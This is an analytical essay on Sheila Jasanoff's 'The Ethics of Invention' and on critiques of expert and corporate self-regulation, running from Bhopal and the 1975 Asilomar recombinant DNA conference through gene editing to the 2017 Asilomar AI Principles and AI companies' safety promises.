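# Sheila Jasanoff's "The Ethics of Invention" and the case against letting AI experts and companies regulate themselves

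## What "The Ethics of Invention" argues

Sheila Jasanoff's *The Ethics of Invention* (2016) is a book for general readers about who should decide which technologies a society lives with. Jasanoff, a professor at the Harvard Kennedy School, argues that technology rules people as much as laws do, and that citizens should take responsibility for it as they do for the leaders they elect. In her view, the people who build or best understand a technology have no special right to decide how it develops. Jasanoff and her co-authors make the same case in *CRISPR Democracy*, an essay that warns against treating the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering as a model for gene editing. Critics of AI companies' safety promises now make similar arguments.

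Jasanoff has a background in law and works in science and technology studies (STS), which studies how science, technology and society shape one another. She was founding chair of Cornell's STS department and founded the Harvard programme that she directs, according to Falling Walls' *Sheila Jasanoff*. The programme's introduction to the field, *What is STS?*, describes two streams of work. One examines science as a social institution, including what makes a fact credible. The other deals with the control of technology and with who should take part in decisions about it. The book belongs mainly to the second stream but borrows heavily from the first. Two of Jasanoff's nine chapters set out concepts, and five cover cases: industrial disasters, genetically modified (GM) crops, human genetics, digital information and the ownership of knowledge. The eighth reviews existing ways of governing innovation,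 and the ninth draws conclusions.

### Three beliefs that hide responsibility

Jasanoff blames three common beliefs for keeping technology out of ethical and political debate. Julián Goñi's *Socio-epistemological challenges of democratic innovation* (2019), the fullest review of the book, gives her definitions of these beliefs with page numbers.

Technological determinism is the belief that a technology, once invented, follows its own course with "an unstoppable momentum" (p. 14) and that society must adapt. Someone who believes this has no reason to ask who chose the technology, or who might have chosen differently. Jasanoff replies that people choose technologies, and that their choices distribute benefits and burdens and channel power (pp. 242–243). In *Technological Innovation Doesn't Have to Make Us Less Human*, a Mother Jones interview from when the book was published, she used the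 example of the Luddites, the British weavers who broke mechanical looms and are remembered as enemies of progress. In her view, the loom brought a new way of living, and somebody should have thought through what it would do to people who were living another way.

The Luddites are poor evidence against determinism, though, because they lost. Richard Joyner (2016), a chemist who reviewed the book for Times Higher Education, gives a better example. The United States and Europe had the same science available, but they now permit quite different things in GM crops and human reproduction.

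In a review for *Nature*, Steven Aftergood describes determinism as a half-conscious belief that innovation is good in itself. That differs from believing that technology is unstoppable, since a person can think a technology unstoppable and dread it. Jasanoff also attacks the belief that innovation is good in itself (p. 114), but showing that people can steer a technology does not show that they should want to.

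Technocracy is rule by technical experts, or the belief that only they are competent to manage technology (p. 19). Technocrats accept that humans are in control, but under technocracy nobody is responsible for deciding whether a technology should exist, though engineers are responsible for whether it works. Jasanoff objects that experts miss relevant facts and, separately, that many of the questions are not technical at all. She argues, for example, that biologists cannot settle when life begins or who counts as a child's natural mother, because such questions belong at least as much to politics, ethics and law (p. 145). She also accuses scientists of sliding from "is" to "ought", so that whatever they cannot yet do seems to them not worth worrying about (p. 251).

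The third belief is that nobody can, or need, think ahead about what will go wrong. In Jasanoff's reading, people imply this when they talk about "unintended consequences" (p. 23). After an accident, the phrase makes a series of decisions look like bad luck. She answers that harm looks unintended because "no single actor is ever in charge of the entire big picture" (p. 41). People have organised the work this way and could organise it differently.

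This last answer is weaker than the other two. Chlorofluorocarbons, one of the book's own examples, harmed the ozone layer for decades before anyone realised, and it is hard to see whose neglected experience would have revealed the damage sooner. Jasanoff does not claim that better foresight is easy to achieve. She told Mother Jones that she distrusts catastrophic predictions as well as cheerful ones. Joyner reports her view that perhaps only a rigorous precautionary principle, which calls for caution before anyone has proved harm, could deal with dangers nobody has thought of.

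The three beliefs support one another (pp. 28–29). If machines determine society's course, people can only try to make them run well, and only experts can judge whether they do. When the machines fail, the experts are excused because the machines are so complex.

### What risk assessors leave out

Governments' main tool for thinking ahead is risk assessment, a systematic public analysis of possible harm before people are exposed to it, followed by regulation where needed (pp. 43–44). Jasanoff grants that this gives citizens a right to know about dangers they cannot see (p. 45), but she criticizes who gets to decide what the analysis is about and what may go into it.

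The trouble begins with framing, which means choosing the questions and risks to discuss before any decision is made. In *We need technologies of humility*, a short piece for the Dutch Rathenau Instituut, Jasanoff writes that risk analysts nearly always take the new technology as given and never ask why anyone needs it. Her earlier article *Technologies of Humility* (2003) gives the example of regulators who test chemicals one at a time and so cannot learn what happens to people exposed to many at once, however refined the tests become. In *The Ethics of Invention*, she asks for a wider frame in which continuity, quality of life and social justice count alongside change, physical safety and economic benefit (p. 58).

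Jasanoff writes that regulators must "almost by definition" ignore knowledge that does not look like science, meaning anything outside peer-reviewed journals and official expert advice (p. 50). Industrial workers may understand the dangers of their workplace better than the design engineers do, but they do not publish. Goñi highlights Jasanoff's example of the grain elevator, in which a geneticist knows about human allergies, while the elevator's operator knows how people actually store and ship seed (p. 99). Finding out whether a modified grain will reach people allergic to it requires both kinds of knowledge. Because what the operator knows rarely gets into a journal, the official account of the risk is incomplete, and experts may think nobody knows something that a worker could have told them.

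Joyner sums up the complaint as technical people marking their own homework. This is self-regulation, in which the scientists or companies that carry out an activity also write and enforce its rules. Scientific self-regulation is older than risk assessment. In the 2003 article, Jasanoff traces it to the American settlement after 1945, in which the state gave scientists money and autonomy in return for discoveries, and scientists policed their own work through peer review. Companies acquired a version of it when regulators left them to run the safety studies on their own products, often with little government supervision. She adds that gaps in knowledge of the long-term effects of many hazardous chemicals came to light only after disasters involving dioxin, PCBs and methyl isocyanate.

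### Bhopal and the thiosulfate clinics

The book discusses the Bhopal disaster at greater length than any other. Just after midnight on 3 December 1984, methyl isocyanate gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant and spread over some of the poorest parts of the city. *Bhopal, Dunsmuir and TRPA1*, a toxicology paper, estimates that about 40 tons leaked in 90 minutes. Thousands died at once or within days, and hundreds of thousands were injured, Jasanoff (2007) writes in her essay *Bhopal's Trials of Knowledge and Ignorance*.

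Relief workers found that one treatment, the cyanide antidote sodium thiosulfate, seemed to help. Its supporters believed that victims had either inhaled hydrogen cyanide or produced cyanide in their bodies by breaking down the gas. Thiosulfate speeds the conversion of cyanide into thiocyanate, which shows up in urine. An early paper in the archive of SOCHARA, an Indian community health organisation, reports that 10 of 19 patients showed an eightfold rise in urinary thiocyanate.

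Government doctors denied that the gas could cause cyanide-like symptoms. Satinath Sarangi, an activist who helped manage a clinic that gave thiosulfate injections, recalls in *Medical crime* that the clinic gave more of them in 20 days than all the government hospitals had in six months. On the night of 24 June 1985, a dozen armed policemen entered the clinic. According to the FMES Institute's *News and Notes*, the authorities shut down a thiosulfate dispensary, seized its records and arrested its doctors. The doctors went to court in July, and in August the court urged the state government to set up a time-bound scheme.

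Jasanoff sees this as the plainest example of lay knowledge being excluded. Victims said from experience that the drug helped. Official doctors said it could not, and their view prevailed although they had "little firm evidence to back up the official stance" (p. 72).

Documents from 1985 complicate her reading. The Indian Council of Medical Research, the government's research body, had recommended thiosulfate that February. The state sanctioned it in April, and it reached local health centres in May, according to another paper in the SOCHARA archive. Volunteer doctors ran Sarangi's clinic and monitored their patients' symptoms. Experts were therefore on both sides, and the victims' testimony agreed with one side. It is also unclear whether the cyanide theory was right. The toxicology paper concludes that people breathed mostly methyl isocyanate itself, which counts against inhaled cyanide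 as the main poison, though not against cyanide forming in the body later. Jasanoff's argument still holds, because it does not depend on whether the drug worked. Officials closed a place where evidence was accumulating and took away the records. This abuse of authority over evidence wronged the dissenting doctors as well as their patients.

Later omissions made the victims' own accounts more important. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* reports that nobody measured exposure at the time and that no structured programme followed the survivors' health over the long term. The research council ended its follow-up studies in 1994. Survivors did not turn against science as a result. Mukherjee (2016) describes them seeking scientific help from organisations such as Greenpeace, and also staging a lunch that purported to contain the chemicals an official report had called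 harmless.

The lawsuits support the point about unintended consequences. Union Carbide persuaded an American judge to send the victims' case to India, then told the Indian court that a "multinational corporation" did not exist in law, so the parent company was not responsible for its subsidiary. The Indian government settled in 1989 for $470 million, which ASEE Prism's *Innovation's Dark Side* (2016) puts at about 15 per cent of what India first demanded. The settlement also ended the official inquiry into the facts, and the people who designed the plant and those who allowed it to stay in a crowded district never had to account for their decisions.

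Goñi accepts most of this but objects to the role it gives citizens. He argues that Jasanoff values them mainly as holders of extra evidence, though they also protest, demand, promise and refuse. By writing of "less elevated points of view" (p. 99), he adds, she even repeats the ranking she means to attack. The objection matters because, if she relied on evidence alone, experts could interview the grain-elevator operators, add the findings to their files and go on deciding everything themselves. Goñi credits her with also arguing that technological choices involve values on which experts have no special authority, which rules this out. But the Bhopal chapter and the passages on risk rely on the argument about evidence.

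### Committees, assessments and consultations

Jasanoff thinks existing attempts to appoint people to bring neglected values back in are inadequate, beginning with ethics committees. They assume that the scientists doing the research can best resolve its dilemmas, perhaps with one or two in-house ethical advisers (p. 234). In practice, oversight often amounts to checking that researchers have ticked the right boxes (pp. 232–233), and a small profession ends up in charge of "ethics" (p. 237). She was harsher in 2003, when she called such committees "end-of-pipe" devices for reassuring the public after the important choices had been made.

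Technology assessment, in which public bodies study an innovation's likely effects, has tended to serve governments that want to calm the public or need a policy on one awkward issue (p. 234). It is also politically fragile. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 to 1995. According to Joyner's summary of Jasanoff's account, party politicians controlled the office too tightly for it to win general respect.

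Jasanoff is more favorable toward public consultation and approves of "GM Nation?", a British exercise in the early 2000s on whether to allow GM crops. It found much opposition to the crops and little enthusiasm for them, which Tony Blair's government did not want to hear. The weakness of such consultation is that officials can set aside results they dislike.

Goñi finds Jasanoff too soft here. He argues that consultation without dialogue gathers opinions nobody has committed to, and may not be worth doing even when governments listen. This criticism of the book seems fair, but it fits her wider work less well. In 2003 she had already written that participation can come too late, harden positions, and shut out new views if everyone has to speak the language of risk assessment. She wanted something closer to public deliberation then, meaning organised discussion in which people without technical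 expertise help set the questions as well as answer them.

### A constitutional settlement

Jasanoff concludes that none of these devices can replace the "constitutional convention" that society's bargain with technology requires (p. 266). She probably does not mean a literal assembly. Her 2011 article, *Constitutional Moments in Governing Science and Technology*, used "constitutional" to describe tacit shifts in American government over 70 years in how far the state's powers reached, who had access to its decisions, and how closely judges reviewed them. A constitutional settlement in this sense would establish who assesses an innovation, whose criteria they use, which affected groups they consult, what safeguards apply, and what remedy is available if the decision proves wrong (p. 249).

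The underlying principle is "equal rights of anticipation" (p. 267). Anticipation means imagining a future and preparing for it, and at present the rich do most of it. Jasanoff sees no reason why their visions should take precedence over those of the poor (p. 257). An episode in the 2003 article suggests what wider anticipation could achieve. In 1998 rumours spread that Monsanto would acquire a technique for making crops produce sterile seed, which would prevent farmers from saving seed to plant the next year. An activist group, the Rural Advancement Foundation International, named the technique the "Terminator" and campaigned worldwide until the company backed down.

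Jasanoff says little more about institutions. She has faith in law, which can "turn back the pages" when science moves ahead of widely shared values (p. 208), and she told Mother Jones that government should act less as a risk regulator than as a public space for deliberation. ASEE Prism's reviewer found no specific prescriptions in the book, and Goñi thought it described the problem richly but offered no clear way out. Joyner identified three remedies in it, which were wiser anticipation, a shift of ownership from individuals towards society, and greater public and private responsibility, but was not persuaded by them. The book leaves open who would convene the settlement, how they would choose the participants, and whether a public could veto a technology that experts judged safe.

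Joyner also suspects that Jasanoff is too optimistic about how far politics can control technology. Monsanto's retreat supports Jasanoff's view, but it took a skilled campaign, with allies such as the Rockefeller Foundation, against one company and a product still years from the market.

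## Asilomar and gene editing: did scientists' self-regulation work?

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, and some of them worried about what they might create. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His group also planned to put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg put off that part of the experiment after another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned him in June 1971 to object. This account comes from *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) by Donald Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, when it wrote its rules for such work.

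By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had spliced together genes for resistance to two antibiotics and inserted them into *E. coli*. Colleagues then asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 his committee asked scientists worldwide to defer two kinds of experiment: experiments that would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids (small loops of bacterial DNA) or to the DNA of other viruses. The moratorium was voluntary, and researchers everywhere observed it.

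The committee had also called for an international meeting, which took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. An estimated 140 to 150 people attended, nearly all of them molecular biologists, and a few of them lawyers. Sixteen reporters also came, on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended. Berg settled the guest list himself. On the last morning he presented a statement that the organisers had written overnight. Cohen protested that he could not support wording he had not seen, but only four or five people voted against the statement. The next day the NIH's new advisory committee adopted it as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

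*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) said that containment should match the estimated risk. Minimal-risk work required little more than lab coats and a ban on eating in the laboratory. For low-risk work, scientists also had to stop sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth. Moderate-risk work required gloves, lower air pressure inside the laboratory than outside, and microbes that grew poorly in the wild. High-risk laboratories needed airlocks, and people had to shower on leaving. The organisers wanted scientists to put off some experiments, including any with DNA from highly dangerous microbes. They expected to be wrong about some of this and asked for continual reassessment.

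The NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. EK1 meant using the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which is unlikely to colonise the human bowel. EK2 strains had to be weak enough that on average only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Researchers had to check the safety of EK3 strains by feeding them to animals. *CRISPR Democracy* attributes the three biological levels to the Asilomar conference, but the organisers' statement describes biological barriers without numbering them.

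### Berg's defence

In *Nature* in 2008, Berg stressed that scientists, not politicians, religious groups or journalists, had "sounded the alarm". He and Singer, another of the organisers, had already made a fuller case in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995). They wrote that the conference had deliberately left out ethics and law, partly for lack of time and partly because the applications that raised such questions were speculative and far off, while public health was urgent. The rules began strict and loosened as evidence came in, and Congress passed no restrictive law. After 20 years and millions of experiments, nobody had documented a hazard to public health.

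The safety record is the most impressive part of this defence, but the least useful for judging whether self-regulation worked. Berg and Singer themselves conclude that the scientists who had thought the work harmless from the start were right. If they were, the record would be much the same without Asilomar. Fredrickson wanted to judge the conference without considering the safety record or the later benefits, because the participants had neither kind of evidence at the time.

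Berg and Singer have a better argument about procedure. Regulators sometimes act on a hazard only after it has hurt people, or keep strict rules long after learning that a risk is small. The biologists stopped promising work before any accident, and the NIH later relaxed its rules. *Governing with public engagement*, a paper on human genome editing, traces two lasting habits to this period: testing in cells and animals before people, and opening new human applications to public review.

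Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, cite the history of the first NIH guidelines as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves. The term "self-regulation" is slightly misleading, though, because the NIH, a government agency, funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA research and could withhold money from anyone who ignored the guidelines. The scientists also had an interest in regulating themselves first. *Trust in Science*, a study of the gene-editing debate, quotes Berg's recollection that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology".

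### "Asilomar-in-memory"

CRISPR-Cas9, a cheap and precise way to edit DNA, revived the argument. In March 2015 a group that included Berg and David Baltimore, another Asilomar organiser, proposed a worldwide moratorium on heritable changes to the human genome. The US National Academies then announced an expert summit and cited Asilomar as a precedent. Jasanoff, Krishanu Saha and J. Benjamin Hurlbut wrote *CRISPR Democracy* that autumn in reply to those plans. *CRISPR Democracy* uses the term "Asilomar-in-memory" for the version of the meeting that scientists like to retell, in which experts foresaw the dangers, dealt with them and won the public's trust.

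Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut first criticise the organisers for excluding ethics and biosecurity from the agenda and giving ecological effects little attention. The scientists did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms, because they felt unable to assess it reliably. Nobody discussed who would own the results or how the results would affect farmers. Americans dominated the meeting, and nobody came from the developing world. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

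These particular charges come from the article, which appeared a year before *The Ethics of Invention*. The book gives the general argument behind them. In it, Jasanoff complains about the slide from "is" to "ought", and Berg and Singer's reason for leaving out ethics is a good example.

Some of the charges are too strong. About 60 of the people invited came from abroad, including the Soviet Union and Japan, though Fredrickson's list contains nobody from Africa, Latin America, India or China. Sixteen reporters attended, so the meeting was hardly private, and Kennedy's complaint is stronger as a complaint about who could vote. The difference between laboratory and industrial scale did come up. Berg and colleagues' statement treated large-scale work as riskier, asked scientists to defer batches of more than ten litres if the product might be harmful, and warned of "serious problems" from later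 use in industry, medicine and agriculture.

The conference also left out biological weapons because many people thought that the Biological Weapons Convention had largely dealt with them, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. The treaty took effect a month after the conference (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). It later emerged that states had defied it.

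The charge about ownership, on the other hand, is stronger than the article makes it. Genetically engineered children may have been a remote prospect in 1975, but Stanford had already applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974. Both men were at Asilomar, and Ananda Chakrabarty of General Electric was there too. In 1980 the Supreme Court allowed him to patent a bacterium that could eat oil, as a Harvard Kennedy School profile of Jasanoff recounts.

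In the early 1970s, before the Asilomar conference, the public debate centred on an ethical question, whether to alter human nature. After the conference it moved to escaped microbes and the regulation of research, according to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the German and American debates. Shortly before the meeting Kenneth Quade, a citizen of Wisconsin, wrote to Berg to remind him that scientists themselves had urged the public to start discussing the moral and political implications of genetic engineering. Quade wanted answers about those implications, but the conference had no session that could provide them.

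Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut want deliberation on gene editing to address four themes: futures, distribution, trust and provisionality. Futures concerns who gets to imagine the lives a technology will make normal. Prenatal testing, for example, let parents prevent the birth of seriously ill children, but it made disability groups fear that others would see their members as accidents. Distribution concerns who benefits. Insulin was the first big medical product of recombinant DNA, and 35 years later some Americans still could not afford it. On trust, they argue that confidence in genetic research took decades to build and needed repeated additions to oversight, so no single meeting could secure it.

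Provisionality means keeping decisions open to revision, including the initial choice of questions. It also includes the right to refuse. In 2011, a minority of 11 on Germany's national ethics council opposed any genetic testing of embryos before implantation, and the majority of 13 approved it only under tight restrictions. The two sides differ most over this right to refuse. Berg praised Asilomar for letting geneticists push research to its limits without endangering public health. That view leaves little room for a society to refuse even when it understands the risks and considers them small.

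### Did the crop disputes prove the critics right?

The critics' main evidence is the backlash against genetically modified crops. Protesters destroyed research plots, consumers organised boycotts, some countries restricted American imports, and the dispute reached the World Trade Organization. *CRISPR Democracy* presents this as citizens reopening all the issues that Asilomar had excluded.

Two essays in *Science* for the fiftieth anniversary extended the criticism. In one, Shobita Parthasarathy, a policy scholar at the University of Michigan, argued that Western scientists had dismissed the experience of the Global South, where civil society groups consulted farmers and some governments contested patents on crops or banned them (Ford School of Public Policy, *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South*, 2025). In the other, *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) wrote that the Asilomar approach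 may protect scientists' autonomy for a while but has ultimately produced "reactive distrust".

It is hard to blame Asilomar, a four-day meeting on laboratory safety, for the later trouble over modified crops. The organisers wanted to know whether experiments could resume and under what conditions, and they got a workable answer. They also wrote that scientists needed to learn how modified organisms survive in nature before anyone attempted large-scale use. American officials made the decisions about crops in the following decades. The Reagan administration chose to regulate the products of genetic engineering under existing laws rather than the process itself, and activists had to sue to get environmental impact statements that the law already required. A broader agenda in 1975 might not have prevented the trouble. Many European shoppers turned against modified food in the late 1990s, soon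 after the "mad cow" crisis had damaged their trust in official assurances about food safety.

The critics have a stronger case when they object to Asilomar as a precedent. The participants handled one question well, but their conference became a model for dealing with questions they had not discussed, and its admirers could then treat anyone who raised those questions as uninformed. Berg and Singer did something like this in 1995, when they blamed "scientific illiteracy" for the survival of special rules on modified plants. Some of those rules may well have been unnecessary, but a farmer who understands the biology can still object to buying patented seed every year.

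### Cambridge writes its own rules

Cambridge, Massachusetts, was a rough test of lay participation. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that Mayor Alfred Vellucci held a special hearing on recombinant DNA on the evening in June 1976 when the NIH announced its guidelines. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in the city. Vellucci asked about the sewers, while the Asilomar scheme dealt with hazards inside the laboratory. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, credits him with turning a national research policy issue into a municipal public health issue.

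The city stopped the research for three months and appointed a review board that included clerical workers, physicians and neighbourhood leaders. The board met twice a week through the autumn. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance that banned P4 work, required strict compliance with the NIH guidelines and created a city biohazards committee. Baltimore, who worked at MIT, complained that Cambridge now prohibited research that the NIH allowed.

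Biotechnology companies came to Cambridge despite its rules. When Biogen was choosing a site in 1980, one of its executives favoured Cambridge because the dispute there was over, while the surrounding towns were still unpredictable. The Genetics Institute first tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules, but gave up after 200 residents turned out to question its plans. It met more opposition in Boston and settled in Cambridge in 1982. By 2024, 90 communities in the area had regulations of their own, and Greater Boston had the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world.

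This is good evidence against the fear that public rules would drive research away, but weaker evidence that the rules attracted the industry. Biogen's American advisers insisted on being close to MIT or Harvard. The industry also flourished in California, where Genentech and Cetus chose sites partly to avoid regulation. Jobs and taxes helped too. Vellucci privately told the head of the Genetics Institute that he would "roast" him at the public hearing but wanted the company in the city.

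The review board was also less radical than its reputation. It said the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering were outside its charge and focused on safety, much as the scientists at Asilomar had done. But it had to be satisfied that the research was safe for the people who lived nearby, and it did not have to worry about Harvard losing grants. Like the operator of Jasanoff's grain elevator, the residents knew things about their surroundings that the experts had not thought to ask about.

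### Germline editing and He Jiankui

Germline editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that the change can pass to later generations. In 1995 Berg and Singer reported that many scientists would not consider it without clear medical benefit and complete safety, which are both technical conditions. In *Human genetic engineering demands more than a moratorium*, Jasanoff (2015) replied to the new call for restraint that knowing science does not teach people how to live well with its power. The organisers of the Washington summit that December went some way towards her position. They called clinical use irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" that the use was appropriate, but they did not explain how anyone would recognise such a consensus.

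In March 2018 Jasanoff and Hurlbut proposed a global observatory for gene editing. This international network would collect ethical and policy responses from different societies, draw attention to neglected views and bring together the people who held them. Eight months later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

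He Jiankui's experiment shows how little a declaration by leading scientists can do by itself. Several American researchers had known of his plans and did not make them public. The NIH of the 1970s could cut off a disobedient laboratory's money, but nobody had comparable power over germline editing worldwide. Hurlbut now directs the Global Observatory for Genome Editing with Jasanoff and Saha. The observatory would not have stopped He's experiment either, since it has no power to forbid anything. Its purpose is to help people decide whether they want heritable editing at all, a question that will remain even if the technique becomes safe.

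### The Spirit of Asilomar

For the anniversary in February 2025, Rice University, Stanford and the Science History Institute organised a meeting with a much broader guest list. "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology" brought together 300 people from 25 countries, including social scientists, artists and members of Indigenous organisations. The agenda now included biological weapons, the release of engineered organisms and AI. The participants issued no joint statement. Over the next three months, groups of them wrote 27 "entreaties", each needing endorsement from only 10 per cent of attendees, according to Rice University.

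Brigitte Nerlich, in Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026), explains why the second meeting may have less lasting effect. In 1975 the scientists promised not to proceed without containment, and the NIH could turn that promise into a rule for the whole field. The 2025 meeting issued entreaties, which ask others to act. The signers did not agree to do anything themselves, so a regulator has nothing to ratify. Nerlich does not want to return to 1975, because she thinks the public was mainly an audience at both meetings.

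Her comparison partly supports a narrow consensus, since specialists with one question and a deadline agreed on something definite, while a more varied group with five broad subjects did not. But regulators can also adopt a recommendation that nobody has promised to follow, and much of the 1975 statement consisted of recommendations about gloves, airlocks and bacterial strains. Some of the entreaties are nearly as concrete, such as one that proposes graded levels of data access for biological AI models, based on the biosafety levels that grew out of the first conference. In 1975 an NIH committee was waiting to adopt the scientists' proposals the next day, but no such body was waiting for the new entreaties. The new meeting's organisers also allowed a text to go forward even if nine-tenths of the participants didn't support it. They could have required a majority and still invited the same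 300 people.

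## How critics turn the argument on AI principles and company promises

Jasanoff has taken part in the argument over AI separately from the book. From 30 November to 2 December 2023, she and two students from her programme, Nicole Bassoff and Aishani Aatresh, held a conference on AI and democracy with Bill de Blasio, a former mayor of New York. About 300 people came, according to the Harvard STS Program's *2023 Newsletter* (2023). The organisers complained in their announcement, the Harvard STS Program's *Conference on AI & Democracy* (2023), that industry leaders dominated the public conversation and insisted "that regulating AI is mostly a matter for technical experts". Jasanoff makes the same complaint about technocracy in *The Ethics of Invention*, though the technocrats there are more often regulators and scientists than company executives.

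The conference opened its main day with the presidents of two American union organisations, the AFL-CIO and the Teamsters. Later panels included a member of the European Parliament, a congressman and Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for her campaign against landmines. The organisers called for a "people's movement" to bring AI under democratic control. They also drafted a statement of principles for governing AI and invited comments. The gathering was much broader than a meeting of engineers, but it was not public deliberation in Jasanoff's sense, because the organisers chose the topics and speakers and framed the questions before others could comment on the draft.

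Her programme later advertised a student town hall for 11 March 2026, *The Future Must Be Human* (2026), as part of a new movement called Humans First. The organisers asked why people accept AI companies' projections as inevitable, the same question Jasanoff raises in her book when she discusses technological determinism. The announcement lists no speakers and does not mention Jasanoff, so her own role is less clear than her programme's support.

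### From ethics committees to AI ethics

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy at the University of Michigan, makes the most direct use of the book against AI self-regulation in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021). He cites Jasanoff's account of ethics bodies that tick boxes and keep "the wheels of research turning" while reassuring the public, and he argues that technology companies have copied the pattern. They publish principles such as fairness, but their ethics boards cannot veto a project. Their engineers discuss how to build a system better but seldom whether to build it.

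Green's best example is the European Commission's expert group on AI, where only four of the 52 members were ethicists. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, had the job of drafting "red lines" that AI applications should not cross. By his account, industry representatives had the red lines removed because they wanted a more positive vision. Green compares this with the topics that the organisers of the 1975 conference kept off their agenda.

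The comparison is fair, but the example also creates a difficulty for the critics, because the Commission, a public authority, appointed the group. If companies can narrow the agenda inside a government's own committee, moving decisions from companies to governments will not by itself change who frames those decisions.

### The Asilomar AI Principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with extreme risks from technology, held a conference on AI at Asilomar itself, which produced 23 principles. According to the institute's account, *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers compiled existing views on how to manage AI, distilled them into draft principles and surveyed the people they had invited. At the meeting, small groups revised the drafts. The organisers then polled everyone and kept the principles that at least 90 per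 cent of participants supported.

Blue and Hogan (2024) argue in *Getting democracy wrong* that this process set the agenda for AI policy, shut out the public, and strengthened industry's control. They cite the articles on gene editing that Jasanoff wrote with Hurlbut and Saha, but not *The Ethics of Invention*. Their title echoes Hurlbut's complaint that the Asilomar model gets democracy wrong.

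Blue and Hogan argue that the agenda served longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority now. They say the principles rest on the assumption that AI will surpass human intelligence, and draw attention away from existing harms such as surveillance and discrimination. The programme partly supports them, since the organisers gave a whole day to human-level AI and superintelligence. But the organisers also gave the first afternoon to jobs and incomes, and the principles cover privacy, shared prosperity and autonomous weapons. Blue and Hogan's criticism of the wording is more convincing. For example, the privacy principle gives people rights over data they generate but does not mention data that others collect about them.

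At least one signatory, University of Washington computer scientist Dan Weld, shared their worry. He objected to a principle about the limits of future AI because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was close. He called that idea "a distraction" from nearer problems such as job losses. The institute published his objection beside the principles.

The public's exclusion is easier to establish, although Blue and Hogan get some details wrong. They say over 1,000 people attended, but the institute's own page, Conn (2017), *Beneficial AI 2017*, lists fewer than 160, and IIIM, a research institute whose director attended, puts the number at 150. The lower figure helps their case, because it makes the meeting about as small as the one in 1975. They also list Meredith Whittaker among the absent critics, but she appears in the group photograph. Kate Crawford, whose critical work on AI they cite,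 spoke on a panel, as did representatives of Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union.

Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science and technology studies at University College London, acknowledges that those guests made the conference more varied than its predecessor, but he thinks it repeated some of the earlier mistakes and produced weak principles (Stilgoe, 2023). He cites neither the book nor Jasanoff's articles in his short opinion piece. The 90 per cent rule may explain some of the weakness. Any group of more than a tenth of the participants could block a principle, so the organisers were likely to end up with statements that hardly anyone there would dispute. A limit on what companies may do with personal data would have been harder to pass than a general endorsement of privacy.

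### Berg's warning about corporate science

Blue and Hogan go too far in claiming that the wealthy people and institutions behind the 2017 meeting all had financial interests in AI. Four of the seven members of the scientific committee were listed only with university posts. But the other three had positions at Microsoft, Google and IBM, and Elon Musk was among the sponsors. The speakers included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, and Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI. All three now run companies whose safety promises are in dispute.

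Blue and Hogan's best evidence comes from Berg, the chief organiser of the 1975 conference. In his 2008 essay, he advised scientists from publicly funded institutions to make "common cause with the wider public" early in a technology's development. He warned that once corporate scientists dominated the research, "it will simply be too late".

This is a serious problem for anyone who cites Asilomar as a precedent for AI companies. Berg was defending self-regulation by publicly funded researchers, whose funding the NIH could cut off. The leading AI developers are companies that raise their own capital and compete with one another, so by Berg's own reasoning his model does not apply to them. His warning does not settle what should replace that model, though, and it applies less to the Future of Life Institute, which does not sell AI.

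### The institute's reply

The Future of Life Institute has become one of the companies' loudest opponents. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which has nearly 32,000 signatures, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter said that decisions about whether to automate away jobs or risk losing control of civilisation "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", and that "governments should step in and institute a moratorium" if the companies would not pause quickly. It also asked for new regulators, and for liability when AI causes harm.

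Blue and Hogan discuss the letter at length without mentioning either of those statements. They present it as an attempt to keep industry in charge, which is hard to reconcile with its request that governments halt industry's most important work. A little over eight months later, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, spoke on the panel about social movements at Jasanoff's conference.

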